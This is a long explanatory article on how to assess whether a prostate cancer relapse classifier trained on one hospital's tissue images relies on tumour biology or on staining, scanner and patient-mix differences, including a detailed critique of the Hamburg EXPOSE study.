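# How to tell whether a relapse classifier trained at one hospital relies on biology or on site-specific variation

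## Relapse classifiers and the sources of variation in tissue images

A relapse classifier is a computer model that uses an image of tumour tissue to estimate the probability that the patient's cancer will return within a set time, such as five years after surgery. Researchers train it on tissue images from past patients whose outcomes they know. Prostate cancer suits this approach because surgeons often remove the whole gland, pathology departments keep the tissue for decades, and a blood test reveals most relapses early. A reliable classifier could help doctors decide which men need further treatment after surgery.

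Training images often come from a single hospital. Besides the tumour, they reflect how that hospital cut, stained and scanned the tissue and which patients it treated. A classifier that relies on these site-specific differences may rank that hospital's patients well but do badly elsewhere, and its accuracy at the training hospital doesn't reveal the problem. To find out what a classifier relies on, an assessor has to know how tissue becomes an image and how a patient's later history becomes a label.

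### From the prostate to a risk score

The tissue comes from a radical prostatectomy, the removal of the whole prostate. The European Association of Urology's *Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (2026) recommend keeping the prostate in formalin for at least 24 hours, which stops decay and hardens the tissue, and then cutting it into slices 3 to 4 millimetres thick. Technicians embed the slices in paraffin wax so that they are firm enough to cut into much thinner sections with a blade. Laboratories choose the section thickness themselves. According to *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, it ranges from 2 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the technician's skill and the wear on the blade add further variation. The sections are nearly transparent until the technician stains them with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin,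 which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the glass slide under magnification.

A whole-slide image is a scan of everything on the glass slide. In *Robust, credible, and interpretable AI-based histopathological prostate cancer grading*, Westhaeusser, Fuhlert and colleagues used biopsy slides of up to 10 billion pixels each. Their other images, of around 10 million pixels, came from tissue microarrays. To make a microarray, a technician punches thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, out of many patients' samples and sets them side by side in a new paraffin block. A section through the block yields one small round spot per core. In *Towards Explainable End-to-End Prostate Cancer Relapse Prediction from H&E Images*, Dietrich, Fuhlert and colleagues (2021) used cores 0.6 millimetres across, and each of their 39 arrays supplied between 129 and 522 images.

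Microarrays make it cheap to study thousands of patients, but they have two drawbacks. All the cores in a block are stained together, and staining differs slightly between blocks, so the colour of a core is a clue to which block it came from. A core may also miss the worst part of a tumour. Dietrich and colleagues removed the most obvious cases, in which the core seemed free of cancer although the man had a high-grade tumour and relapsed within two years. Because that filter uses the outcome, the remaining images are probably easier to classify than those a clinic would see.

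Software next cuts the image into patches; Dietrich and colleagues took 64 squares of 256 by 256 pixels from each core. In many recent systems a foundation model, a large image model pretrained on many tissue images, converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, a study of prostate cancer relapse from the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, use embeddings of 768 numbers. Pooling then merges the lists for all patches into one list for the whole image, in the simplest case by averaging. The classifier itself can be very small:

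risk = σ(w · z̄ + b)

Here z̄ is the average embedding, w holds one weight for each number in z̄, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Since w · z̄ equals the average of w · z over the patches, each patch contributes separately to w · z̄. Dietrich and colleagues use attention pooling, in which the network learns how much each patch should count, so a few patches can dominate the score.

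If the foundation model is left unchanged, only w and b are fitted to the relapse data. The classifier therefore receives any information about stain or scanner that the foundation model encodes, and training determines how much weight that information gets.

### Relapse, censoring and AUROC

Prostate cells release a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) into the blood. After the prostate is removed, PSA should fall to almost nothing, and a later rise, called biochemical recurrence, suggests that some cancer cells survived. In the Hamburg data of Westhaeusser and colleagues, recurrence means a PSA of 0.2 nanograms per millilitre that keeps rising at later visits. The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network uses anything above 0.1, according to *High-risk biochemical recurrence in prostate cancer*, while the EAU guidelines name a level above 0.4 and rising as the best predictor of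 metastases. A man whose PSA levels off at 0.15 would therefore be labelled as relapsed under the US definition but not the Hamburg one, even though his tissue is the same.

Even after a confirmed rise, detectable metastases take seven to eight years to appear on average, and in some men they never do. Witte and colleagues use a broader label that also includes metastasis, death from prostate cancer and unplanned further therapy. Doctors decide whether to give further therapy, so the label partly records their decisions.

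Many patients' records end before any relapse, because the study closed or the man stopped coming to follow-up. Such patients are called censored, and they made up 80% of Dietrich and colleagues' patients. A survival model, which estimates risk over time, can still use data from a man who stayed well for three years and then moved away. A classifier that predicts relapse within five years can't be trained on his case, because nobody knows whether he relapsed by then. Witte and colleagues therefore kept only men who relapsed within five years or had at least five years of follow-up.

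That rule biases the sample toward men who relapse. If 20 of 100 men relapse early and 30 of the other 80 drop out before year five, the rule leaves 70 men and raises the relapse rate from 20% to 29%. A hospital that loses track of more healthy patients will therefore appear to have a higher relapse rate.

The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who relapsed gets a higher score than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

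| Patient | Relapsed within five years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 |
| B | yes | 0.40 |
| C | no | 0.60 |
| D | no | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.10 |

Men A and B relapsed and C, D and E did not, which makes six pairs of one man who relapsed and one who did not. A scored higher than C, D and E. B scored higher than D and E but lower than C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would make the probabilities badly wrong but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

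### Tissue structures that carry prognosis

Pathologists have long predicted the course of prostate cancer from the shape of its glands. In Gleason grading, pattern 3 means separate, well-formed glands, pattern 4 means fused or poorly formed glands, and pattern 5 means mostly sheets or single cells instead of glands. The Gleason score adds two patterns, as in 3+4=7, and the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) sorts the scores into five grade groups. According to the EAU guidelines, this grading is the strongest prognostic factor for the disease.

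Cribriform glands, a form of pattern 4, are masses of tumour cells with sieve-like holes. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* links them to aggressive disease, and the EAU wants pathologists to report them separately. It asks the same for intraductal carcinoma, tumour growing inside existing ducts, because men who have it relapse more often.

An assessor can compare what a classifier uses with these structures, but a model might also pick up a real sign of aggressive disease that no grading scheme includes. The image also lacks some predictors of relapse. For example, tumour cells at the cut surface of the removed prostate independently raise the risk of a PSA rise, but a core from the middle of the tumour does not include that surface. A classifier that captured all the biology in a core would therefore still make many mistakes, so a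 modest AUROC is not evidence that a classifier relies on the wrong cues.

### Three sources of site-specific variation

Site-specific variation means everything that differs between hospitals. It includes acquisition variation, the differences between images that come from fixing, cutting, staining or scanning the tissue and have nothing to do with the disease. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists fixation time, staining protocol, section thickness, scanner optics, colour calibration and image compression among the causes. In the microarrays of Westhaeusser and colleagues, the standard section thickness was 2.5 micrometres in Hamburg, 4 at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore and 5 at New York University. Images that share one protocol and one scanner form an acquisition domain, and a single hospital can produce several of these over the years.

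Hospitals also differ in patient mix. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, compared the hospitals that contributed to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumour samples, and found that disease stage varied between them in all six cancers examined. Research collections can be even less balanced. In the Johns Hopkins data, fewer than 1% of patients were censored, partly because one of its two source collections consisted of men whose PSA had risen. If a training set combined those images with Hamburg's, knowing that an image came from Johns Hopkins would predict relapse better than any feature of the tissue.

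Finally, clinical practice can change the relapse label without changing the tumour. Hamburg followed its patients up once a year, whereas the nine Japanese centres in *Incidence and Short- to Intermediate-Term Oncological Outcomes of Pathological T0 Prostate Cancer* measured PSA every three months and would generally record the same recurrence sooner. Treatment matters more. UroToday's *AUA 2026* (2026), a report from the American Urological Association's annual meeting, describes three randomised trials in which radiotherapy soon after surgery reduced PSA failure in men with locally advanced tumours or tumour at the cut surface. A hospital that routinely offers this treatment will record fewer relapses from equally dangerous cancers. The tumour grade, which an assessor might use for comparison, also depends on the laboratory. *Interlaboratory Gleason grading variation affects treatment*,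 a Dutch study of 30,509 patients, starts from substantial differences in grading within one country.

A feature can be both biological and site-specific. For example, if one hospital receives the advanced cases of a whole region, its slides will contain more pattern 5 and more cribriform glands, and a program could guess the hospital from those structures alone. A relapse classifier should still use them, so removing every feature that identifies a hospital would also remove useful information about the disease.

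A single feature can reflect both biology and site-specific variation. Cancer nuclei tend to take up more haematoxylin than normal ones, so dark nuclei are a sign of malignancy, but longer staining also darkens nuclei. The useful distinction is therefore between the effects of disease and those of image acquisition, including staining. Patient mix and clinical practice are separate complications.

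### Four questions for an assessor

"Does the classifier rely on biology?" is too broad for any one test. It breaks into four narrower questions.

1. Could acquisition predict relapse in the training data? In images from one hospital, anything that all of them share is harmless in this respect, because it cannot separate the men who relapsed from the men who did not. The danger lies in what varied within the hospital. The Hamburg archive covers operations from 1992 to 2014, long enough for both laboratory habits and the typical patient to change. If the two changed together, the look of a slide carries information about the outcome.

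2. Do the features contain acquisition information? A classifier cannot use what its embeddings lack. They seldom lack it: Howard and colleagues found that networks could identify a slide's hospital with high accuracy.

3. Does the classifier use it? Information can sit in an embedding and have almost no influence on the score, if the weights give it none. To settle this, someone has to change the acquisition information and see whether the predictions move.

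4. Does accuracy survive when acquisition changes? For patients at another hospital this matters most. It is also the hardest result to interpret, since a fall in accuracy has several possible causes, and a classifier with a bad habit can pass if the new hospital happens to share the pattern that the habit depends on.

### Shortcuts and sensitivity

A poor result at a new hospital can have two different causes. One is a shortcut, a cue the model uses that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. If patients A, B and C from the earlier five-patient example were in a block that came out dark, and D and E in a pale one, a model that responds only to darkness would give the first three one high score and the other two one low score. Four pairs would be in the right order and two would be tied, so the AUROC would again be 5/6, or 0.83, although the model uses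 no biology. In a laboratory where every slide comes out dark, the same model would give all patients the same score, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

Howard and colleagues found a similar problem when predicting whether patients with squamous lung cancer would go three years without progression. Their model's AUROC was 0.589 when slides from the same hospitals appeared in both the training and test data, but 0.485, no better than guessing, when they kept each hospital's slides in only one of the two sets. The model's modest performance in the first test therefore came from differences between hospitals.

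A classifier can be sensitive to site-specific variation without using it as a shortcut. Even if it uses only gland structure, it may lose accuracy on images from other hospitals, because a thicker section or a longer stain changes how the same glands look and so changes their embeddings. A shortcut, by contrast, inflates accuracy at the hospital where the classifier was trained.

Westhaeusser and colleagues, for example, trained a baseline model on images from one scanner and one protocol, then tested it on differently prepared images from the same group of patients. They measured performance with the concordance index, which is related to AUROC but also takes account of who relapsed sooner. The index was 0.645 on standard images, 0.595 on images from another scanner and 0.560 on sections 1 micrometre thick. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller maximum loss, 6.2 percentage points.) Patient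 mix and clinical practice were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the losses. The model also cannot have used the choice of scanner as a shortcut, because every training image came from the same one. It could still have relied on a subtler cue, such as the colour differences between blocks, which a new scanner would also disturb.

A second model from the same study makes that less likely but does not rule it out. It was trained on images from both scanners and from a second batch of cores, with added techniques meant to make it robust. It scored 0.645 on images from the other scanner, compared with the baseline's 0.595. If much of the baseline's accuracy on standard images had come from a shortcut that the new training removed, the second model should have scored lower on those images. It scored higher, 0.667 compared with 0.645, but it also had more than twice as many training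 images, which alone could hide a small loss.

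## The Hamburg study of a prostate cancer relapse classifier

In August 2026, Witte and colleagues in Hamburg published EXPOSE, another method meant to keep a classifier accurate when acquisition changes. They took embeddings from an existing foundation model, identified which parts differ between two scanners, and set those parts to zero before training a relapse classifier. They also published pictures of the tissue that the most important features respond to, so the study shows how much such pictures add to the accuracy figures.

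### Six image sets from one archive

The Hamburg archive holds 69,251 microarray images from 17,700 men. Witte and colleagues dropped poor-quality images and men without a known five-year outcome, then divided the rest into six sets.

| Set | Images | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 8,141 | Hamburg standard: first core, 2.5 µm section, 4 min haematoxylin, 1 min 20 s eosin, Aperio scanner |
| ScanB | 8,141 | As ScanA, but with a 3DHistech scanner at twice the magnification |
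| ScanA.spot | 8,181 | As ScanA, but with a second core from another region of the prostate |
| ScanA.thin | 1,951 | As ScanA, but with 1 µm sections |
| ScanA.thick | 1,950 | As ScanA, but with 10 µm sections |
| ScanA.long | 1,951 | As ScanA, but with 40 min haematoxylin and 10 min eosin |

(These figures add up to 30,315, although the paper's text gives a total of 24,588.)

The pairing of ScanA with ScanB is the strongest part of the design. Both sets show the same stained spots, and software aligned each pair of images so that each gland appears in the same place in both. The patient, tumour, section and stain are identical, so any difference within a pair comes from the scanner.

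In the other four sets, the tissue changes along with the protocol, which makes a loss of accuracy harder to explain. Westhaeusser and colleagues used what appear to be the same images under older names, and report details about the second core that the EXPOSE paper omits. The laboratory processed the second core at a different time from the first and with a different lot of reagents. The first core was also the one that the collecting pathologist considered most characteristic of the patient's cancer, so a classifier should do somewhat worse on the second core even if the laboratory had treated both the same way.

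Witte and colleagues say the thin, thick and long-stained images show other slices of the first core, while Westhaeusser and colleagues describe them as different spots from the cancerous area. In both accounts, the tissue is not exactly the same as in ScanA. Sections of 1 and 10 micrometres are also outside the routine range, and 40 minutes in haematoxylin is ten times the Hamburg standard. These three sets therefore test the classifier on more extreme differences than would usually exist between two ordinary hospitals.

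### Rewriting embeddings as sparse features

Witte and colleagues cropped a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels from the centre of each spot and shrank it from 40x to 5x magnification, leaving 256 by 256 pixels. Each remaining pixel covers about 2 micrometres, based on the scale that Westhaeusser and colleagues give for the Aperio scanner. Gland outlines are still visible at that resolution, but a nucleus is only a few pixels wide.

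The foundation model H0-mini converts patches of this image into embeddings. Its developers trained it to reproduce the outputs of a larger model, H-Optimus-0.

A single number in an embedding rarely has one meaning. It may rise with crowded nuclei, with a darker stain and with a sharper lens, and setting it to zero would remove some information about all of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a longer list of features, of which few are active at once. Ideally each feature then stands for one thing. In EXPOSE the autoencoder turns the 768 numbers of an embedding, z, into 3,840 features, h, and then rebuilds an approximation of z, written ẑ:

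h = ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, b_e and b_d are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second formula amounts to a sum of fixed patterns:

ẑ = b_d + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h₃₈₄₀d₃₈₄₀

Each d is a list of 768 numbers for one feature, and each h is the strength of that feature in the patch. If only features 12 and 907 are active, the reconstruction is b_d plus d₁₂ and d₉₀₇, each multiplied by its h.

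Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity small:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which Witte and colleagues set to 0.00001. Because there are five times as many features as numbers in the embedding, many combinations of features could rebuild the same patch. The second term favours combinations with a small total, which usually means few active features.

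Neither term refers to relapse, scanners or biology. Suppose one scanner gives every gland edge a slightly bluer tint. The solution with the smallest L may be a single feature for gland edges that responds a little more strongly on that scanner, with no separate feature for the tint. Minimizing L therefore doesn't guarantee that disease and acquisition end up in different features. Witte and colleagues present whether they do as an open question that their experiments address. They don't report how many features are active in a typical patch, so it is unclear how sparse the new list is.

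The researchers trained the autoencoder on ScanA and ScanB together, froze its weights, and averaged each feature over all the patches of a spot. The result, h̄, is a list of 3,840 numbers for each image.

### Finding and masking the scanner features

A linear classifier then predicts which scanner produced an image:

P(ScanB) = σ(v · h̄ + c)

Here v holds one weight per feature and c is a constant. Because features can't be negative, a feature with a positive weight points to ScanB and one with a negative weight to ScanA. Every core appears once in each set, so neither the mix of patients nor their outcomes can help the scanner classifier.

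Witte and colleagues ranked the features by these weights and masked the top k, trying 13 values of k from 2 to 3,500. They compared three rankings: the most positive weights first, the most negative first, and the largest absolute values first. The relapse classifier uses the features that remain:

risk = σ(w · (m ⊙ h̄) + b)

The list m contains 0 for each masked feature and 1 for every other feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Witte and colleagues trained this classifier on ScanA alone. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for choosing settings (the validation images) and 15% for the final test. No patient appears in more than one part.

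A feature with a large weight can still have little effect if it is almost never active. To check for this, Witte and colleagues mapped the features by how their activity changed between paired images. The features with large scanner weights were also the ones whose activity shifted. Ranking features by positive weight gave the most consistent results on the validation images, so the team used that ranking for the main experiments.

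### The accuracy results

The paper gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than guessing. Each entry below is the average of five training runs with different random seeds. The base model is a linear classifier on the original embeddings, without the autoencoder.

| Set | Base model | All sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
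| ScanB | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| ScanA.spot | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| ScanA.thin | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| ScanA.thick | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| ScanA.long | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| Average of ScanA and ScanB | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| Average of the four unseen sets | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

The base model scores about 7 points lower on the four datasets not used in training than on the two that Witte and colleagues used to develop the method. Masking 3,500 features raises the average score on the four unseen datasets from 61.42 to 62.16, closing about a tenth of that gap.

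Most of this gain comes from ScanA.spot, which rises by 2.36 points. The laboratory deliberately changed the section thickness or the staining time in three sets, ScanA.thick, ScanA.long and ScanA.thin. ScanA.thick gains 1.45 points and ScanA.long gains 1.00, but ScanA.thin loses 1.85, so the average for the three rises by only 0.20 points, from 60.11 to 60.31.

The loss on thin sections comes from the autoencoder. Replacing the original embeddings with sparse features lowers performance there by 2.70 points before any masking. Masking 3,500 of the sparse features improves performance on all four unseen sets by 0.85 to 2.21 points compared with leaving them unmasked. This is the fairer comparison for judging the masking step alone, and it supports the authors. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole method would compare it with the simpler base model.

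### A change of scanner that cost nothing

The base model did no worse on ScanB than on ScanA, although it had never trained on a ScanB image. The difference between the scanners therefore did not reduce this model's accuracy, so there was no lost accuracy for masking scanner features to recover.

The relapse classifier could not have used scanner differences as a shortcut either, because all its training images came from one scanner. The autoencoder trained on images from both scanners, but without relapse labels.

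Any acquisition shortcut in ScanA would have to come from something that varied within the set, such as colour differences between microarray blocks. Scanners differ in colour too, so a feature that separates ScanA from ScanB might also respond to differences between blocks. Masking that feature would then unintentionally weaken any shortcut based on block colour. If the classifier had depended heavily on such a shortcut, its AUROC on ScanA should have dropped, because men from the same blocks probably appear in both the training and test data. Masking 3,500 features changed the AUROC from 69.20 to 69.23. Either block colour contributed little or the remaining features still encode it.

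The second scanner's small effect is harder to explain, because the baseline network of Westhaeusser and colleagues did lose accuracy on what appears to be the same change of scanner. One possible reason is that Witte and colleagues shrank their images to 5x magnification, which would remove many differences in sharpness, while the baseline network worked at 20x.

The foundation model may also have helped. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) includes a plot of H-Optimus-0 embeddings of the same tissue from several scanners. The cloud of points keeps a similar shape from one scanner to the next, as if the scanner had simply moved it. Suppose H0-mini behaves the same way, so that a new scanner adds a fixed list of numbers δ to every average embedding z̄. A linear classifier then computes

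w · (z̄ + δ) + b = (w · z̄ + b) + w · δ

Because the extra term, w · δ, is the same for every patient, it doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. It would still shift the predicted probabilities, so a clinic that treats every man above a fixed risk could treat too many men or too few.

*DistillPath* (2026) reports results for H0-mini itself on PLISM, a collection in which the same tissue appears under different stains and scanners. One test measures how often the embedding of the matching piece of tissue is among the ten most similar. The median accuracy was 0.798 when only the scanner changed, 0.224 when only the stain changed, and 0.111 when both did. The pattern was similar in Hamburg, where the base model's performance did not drop on the new scanner but fell 6.5 points under long staining.

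Witte and colleagues therefore searched for acquisition features using pairs of images that differed in scanner, a change to which their foundation model is comparatively insensitive. Pairs that differed in stain might have revealed more damaging features, although they would have matched less closely because the long-stained images show different slices. Other foundation models may also be more sensitive to a new scanner. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026), which tested 14 of them, describes scanner differences as a common source of variation whose effects are still poorly understood.

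### The 340 features that remain

When the features are ranked with the most positive weights first, the list starts with those most typical of ScanB, continues with those that barely distinguish the scanners, and ends with those most typical of ScanA. Masking the first 3,500 of the 3,840 features should therefore leave the 340 most typical of ScanA. Witte and colleagues describe what remains after masking as "domain-independent", but at this setting the remaining features should be among the best for recognising ScanA.

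The paper doesn't list these features, so this conclusion depends on its description of the ranking. Printing the scanner weights of the 340 from the study's code would confirm or refute it. Features that are never active could complicate the picture, because their weights mean little. The validation results do at least show how much the choice of features matters:

| Ranking, with 3,500 features masked | What should remain | ScanA | ScanB |
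|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | All 3,840 features | 71.45 | 70.97 |
| Most positive first | The 340 most typical of ScanA | 71.44 | 70.44 |
| Most negative first | The 340 most typical of ScanB | 69.72 | 69.25 |
| Largest absolute value first | The 340 with the least scanner information | 68.81 | 68.73 |

At this setting, the ranking by absolute value did worst. It should have done best if the benefit came from removing scanner information, because it removes the features that identify either scanner. Masking the features most typical of ScanA worked best on both scanners. It left accuracy on ScanA unchanged but lowered it by half a point on ScanB, so the gap between the scanners grew from 0.48 to 1.00 points. The change is small, but a method for reducing scanner dependence should narrow the gap.

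This matters for the unseen sets because all four came from ScanA's scanner. A classifier restricted to features that respond well on that scanner might do better on them for that reason alone. Images from a third scanner would help to test this.

A more favourable possible explanation is that masking removes noise from the risk score. A feature that responds mainly on ScanB is nearly inactive in the ScanA training images, so training barely constrains its relapse weight. If a thick section or a long stain activates that feature, it adds noise to the score. Removing such features could then help with new stains and sections even if plenty of scanner information remained. But in that case, most of the benefit should come from masking the first few hundred features. With up to 1,024 features masked, the average on the unseen sets never rose above 61.03, below the base model's 61.42. It reached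 61.35 with 2,048 masked and passed the base model only at 3,000.

The benefit appears only after the classifier has lost most of its inputs, so it may come from having fewer inputs. A classifier with 340 weights is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data than one with 3,840. Its results also vary far less between training runs. On ScanA.long, for example, the standard deviation falls from 1.09 points to 0.06.

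The obvious control is to mask 3,500 features at random, retrain the relapse classifier and compare its AUROC. Witte and colleagues did mask features at random, but they report the effect only on the Domain Robustness Index, which measures whether similar embeddings tend to share an outcome or an acquisition domain. Random masking barely changed the index until they had removed about 1,000 features, whereas masking by scanner weight raised it. They take this as evidence that the improvement comes from removing acquisition information, not just information in general. That is reasonable for the index at small k, but it doesn't establish what causes the AUROC gain, which appears only when 3,000 or more features are masked.

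The same results are also relevant to the paper's claim that relapse and scanner information are "partly disentangled". On the paper's map, features with large relapse weights mostly have scanner weights close to zero. The 3,500 masked features should include nearly all of those scanner-neutral features, yet accuracy on ScanA hardly changed without them. Relapse information must therefore be present in many features, including some that are typical of a scanner. A classifier can give large weights to one group of features even when another group contains much the same information.

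### The choice of k and the size of the error

Witte and colleagues report the gain at k = 3,500, which was the best of 13 settings on the same four sets used to measure that gain. On the validation images from ScanA and ScanB, the best setting for the chosen ranking was k = 256, which scores below the base model on the unseen sets. The paper reports both settings and states that the best k depends on whether the images come from a familiar acquisition domain.

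Choosing a setting on test data usually makes a result look better than it is, though the effect may be modest here. An assessor who chose k by its average result on any three of the unseen sets and tested it on the fourth would choose k = 3,500 all four times, according to the full results in the paper's appendix. The check isn't independent, because the sets share patients, but it shows that no single set determined the choice. In practice, though, a hospital with images from only one protocol has no unseen sets for choosing k, and the validation results would lead it to choose k = 256.

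Sampling error is a bigger problem. The standard deviations in the paper describe how much the results vary when the same model trains again from another random start. The test patients stay the same each time, so a figure such as 62.67 ± 0.06 gives no indication of how the model would do on a different group of men. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for that:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

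A is the AUROC as a fraction, n₁ is the number of men who relapsed, and n₀ is the number who did not. Q₁ is A/(2 − A), and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A).

A 15% test share comes to about 1,220 images for each of the three large sets and 290 for each of the three small ones. The paper doesn't state how many of these men relapsed. *Deep Learning-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Prediction on Electronic Health Records* (Fuhlert, 2025) gives a recurrence rate of 21.1% for the whole archive, and excluding men with short follow-up raises that share. If 30% of the test patients relapsed, the standard error is about 1.7 points for a large set and 3.7 for a small one. Assuming 25% or 35% instead makes little difference. The range within two standard errors of the base model's 58.17 on thick sections would be about 51 to 66.

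The difference between two models' AUROCs is more certain than either AUROC alone, because both models are tested on the same patients and tend to make errors on the same ones. The gain in certainty depends on the correlation between the two AUROCs, which the paper doesn't report. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45, times that of a single AUROC. That would be roughly 0.8 points for a large set and 1.7 for a small one.

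On that assumption, the gain of 2.36 on ScanA.spot is about three standard errors and probably real. The gains on thick and long-stained sections and the loss on thin ones are each about one standard error or less, so chance could easily explain them. The average gain of 0.74 is also about one standard error at best. The ScanA.spot gain is for a second core, where the tissue differs as well as the reagents, so it can't show that masking protects a classifier against changes in stain or section thickness.

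The drop in accuracy on altered slides is better supported. It appears in all three small sets, and Westhaeusser and colleagues also found losses in accuracy when they tested a very different model under the same kinds of change.

### The images that activate the features most

Witte and colleagues also looked at the features with the most extreme weights in each classifier. For a scanner feature, they show the three spots with the highest average activity in each of ScanA and ScanB, with heatmaps that mark where the feature responds. For a relapse feature, they show the three patches with the strongest response in each set and the surrounding tissue.

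The relapse features responded mostly to coherent tissue structures on both scanners. The scanner features often responded to similar or identical tissue on both scanners, but some also responded to the background. The authors conclude that sparse features mostly represent visual patterns that don't depend on the scanner, and that scanner features more often capture what they call dataset-specific shortcuts.

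Witte and colleagues selected the scanner features because they distinguish two scanners, yet many of these features also respond to tissue. The relapse features' response to tissue is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier relies on biology.

For example, a feature might respond to the edges of glands with a strength of 0.6 on ScanA and 0.9 on ScanB. If each heatmap has its own colour scale, the two look the same, with gland edges bright and everything else dark, but the strength of the response still identifies the scanner. A relapse feature that responds to glands could vary with stain or section thickness in the same way, and its strongest patches would still show good tissue.

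The two kinds of picture are also hard to compare. A heatmap of a whole spot can show that a feature responds to the background, whereas a feature's three strongest patches may all contain tissue even if the feature also responds to bare glass. Part of the apparent contrast between relapse features and scanner features could therefore come from how the authors displayed them.

A response to the background may well help the scanner classifier, for which the background is a legitimate clue. It would be a "shortcut" for relapse only if the background predicted relapse in ScanA and the relapse classifier used it. The paper doesn't test either condition.

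"Coherent tissue structures" is also a broad description. The authors don't say whether the relapse features correspond to fused glands, cribriform glands, sheets of tumour cells or harmless tissue around the tumour. Two authors, Lennartz and Sauter, work at Hamburg's Institute of Pathology, but the paper reports no formal review in which pathologists name the structures or judge them without knowing which feature they belong to. The authors propose that experts evaluate a small set of important features in future work.

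### The limits of a single hospital

Witte and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one foundation model and one basic type of sparse autoencoder, and that they identified the scanner features from a single pair of acquisition domains. They also say that the improvement isn't uniform and that thin sections remain difficult.

The Hamburg study used only one foundation model. In a conference abstract, Witte and Sauter report that they fine-tuned six foundation models on prostate images from several acquisition domains and found that robustness varied with both the model and the domain. A different model might therefore have lost accuracy on ScanB, and there would then have been a real fault for masking scanner features to correct.

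EXPOSE has practical advantages. It leaves the foundation model unchanged, needs only small linear classifiers once the autoencoder is trained, and lists the features it removes so that other researchers can inspect them. Other groups use matched images to retrain the foundation model itself, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends doing this after pretraining. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, such training raised a score for matching the same tissue across scanners from 0.91 to about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A higher score means that embeddings of the same tissue agree more closely, which doesn't by itself make relapse predictions more accurate.

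All six EXPOSE sets come from one population of patients in Hamburg. The study can therefore show how accuracy changes with the scanner, section or stain, but not how it changes with a different mix of patients, another policy on treatment after surgery or another schedule of PSA tests. The group already had images suitable for a first test of these differences, since Westhaeusser and colleagues had tested their own models on microarrays from New York and Baltimore.

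## Checking whether acquisition predicts relapse in the training data

A model can learn a shortcut only if the cue predicts relapse in its training data. An assessor can therefore expose many possible shortcuts, and rule out others, using a spreadsheet of each man's outcome and the history of his slide, without opening any images. For example, if men with dark slides relapsed exactly as often as men with pale ones, training does not reward the model for treating darkness as a sign of risk.

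### How acquisition and relapse become linked inside one hospital

The most obvious link between acquisition and relapse is time. If a laboratory replaces its scanner or switches stain suppliers in the same year that doctors change their criteria for radiotherapy, a slide's appearance predicts relapse.

Networks can often detect the year a slide was prepared. In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) trained them to separate melanoma slides that the same institute had prepared two years apart, where guessing would score 50%. On slides from Kiel, the networks reached 82.0% for 2014 against 2016 and 83.5% for 2015 against 2017, but only 56.7% for 2016 against 2018. On slides from Heidelberg, they reached 56.1% and 63.2%. The researchers suggest that abrupt changes of protocol may make some years easy to separate. The Kiel figures would fit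 a single change around the end of 2015, since both easy comparisons span that date and the hard one doesn't. This is a guess, because some of the test sets may have held as few as ten slides per year, but the laboratory's records could show whether the protocol changed then.

The way relapse is labelled can link surgery date to outcome even more strongly. Suppose a hospital closes its database at the end of 2014 and, like Witte and colleagues, drops men without a known five-year outcome. A man who had surgery in 2012 can't have five years of follow-up by then, so he enters the data only if he relapsed. Every man in the data who had surgery in 2010 or later is therefore a relapse case, and anything that marks a slide as recent predicts the label. The Hamburg paper gives no closing date for follow-up, so readers can't tell whether this affected its data. Leaving out everyone who had surgery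 less than five years before the closing date, including the men who relapsed, fixes the problem.

Researchers who need more positive cases sometimes collect them separately. Bustos, Payá and colleagues (*xDEEP-MSI*, 2021) used microarray cores to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic defect found in some bowel cancers. In their main collection, which 25 Spanish hospitals had gathered by 2013, 7.4% of patients had the defect. The team then added patients seen from 2017 onward at one hospital in Alicante, 34% of whom had it. They listed the project, the patient and the glass slide as possible sources of bias, and found that their baseline model's features were associated with all three.

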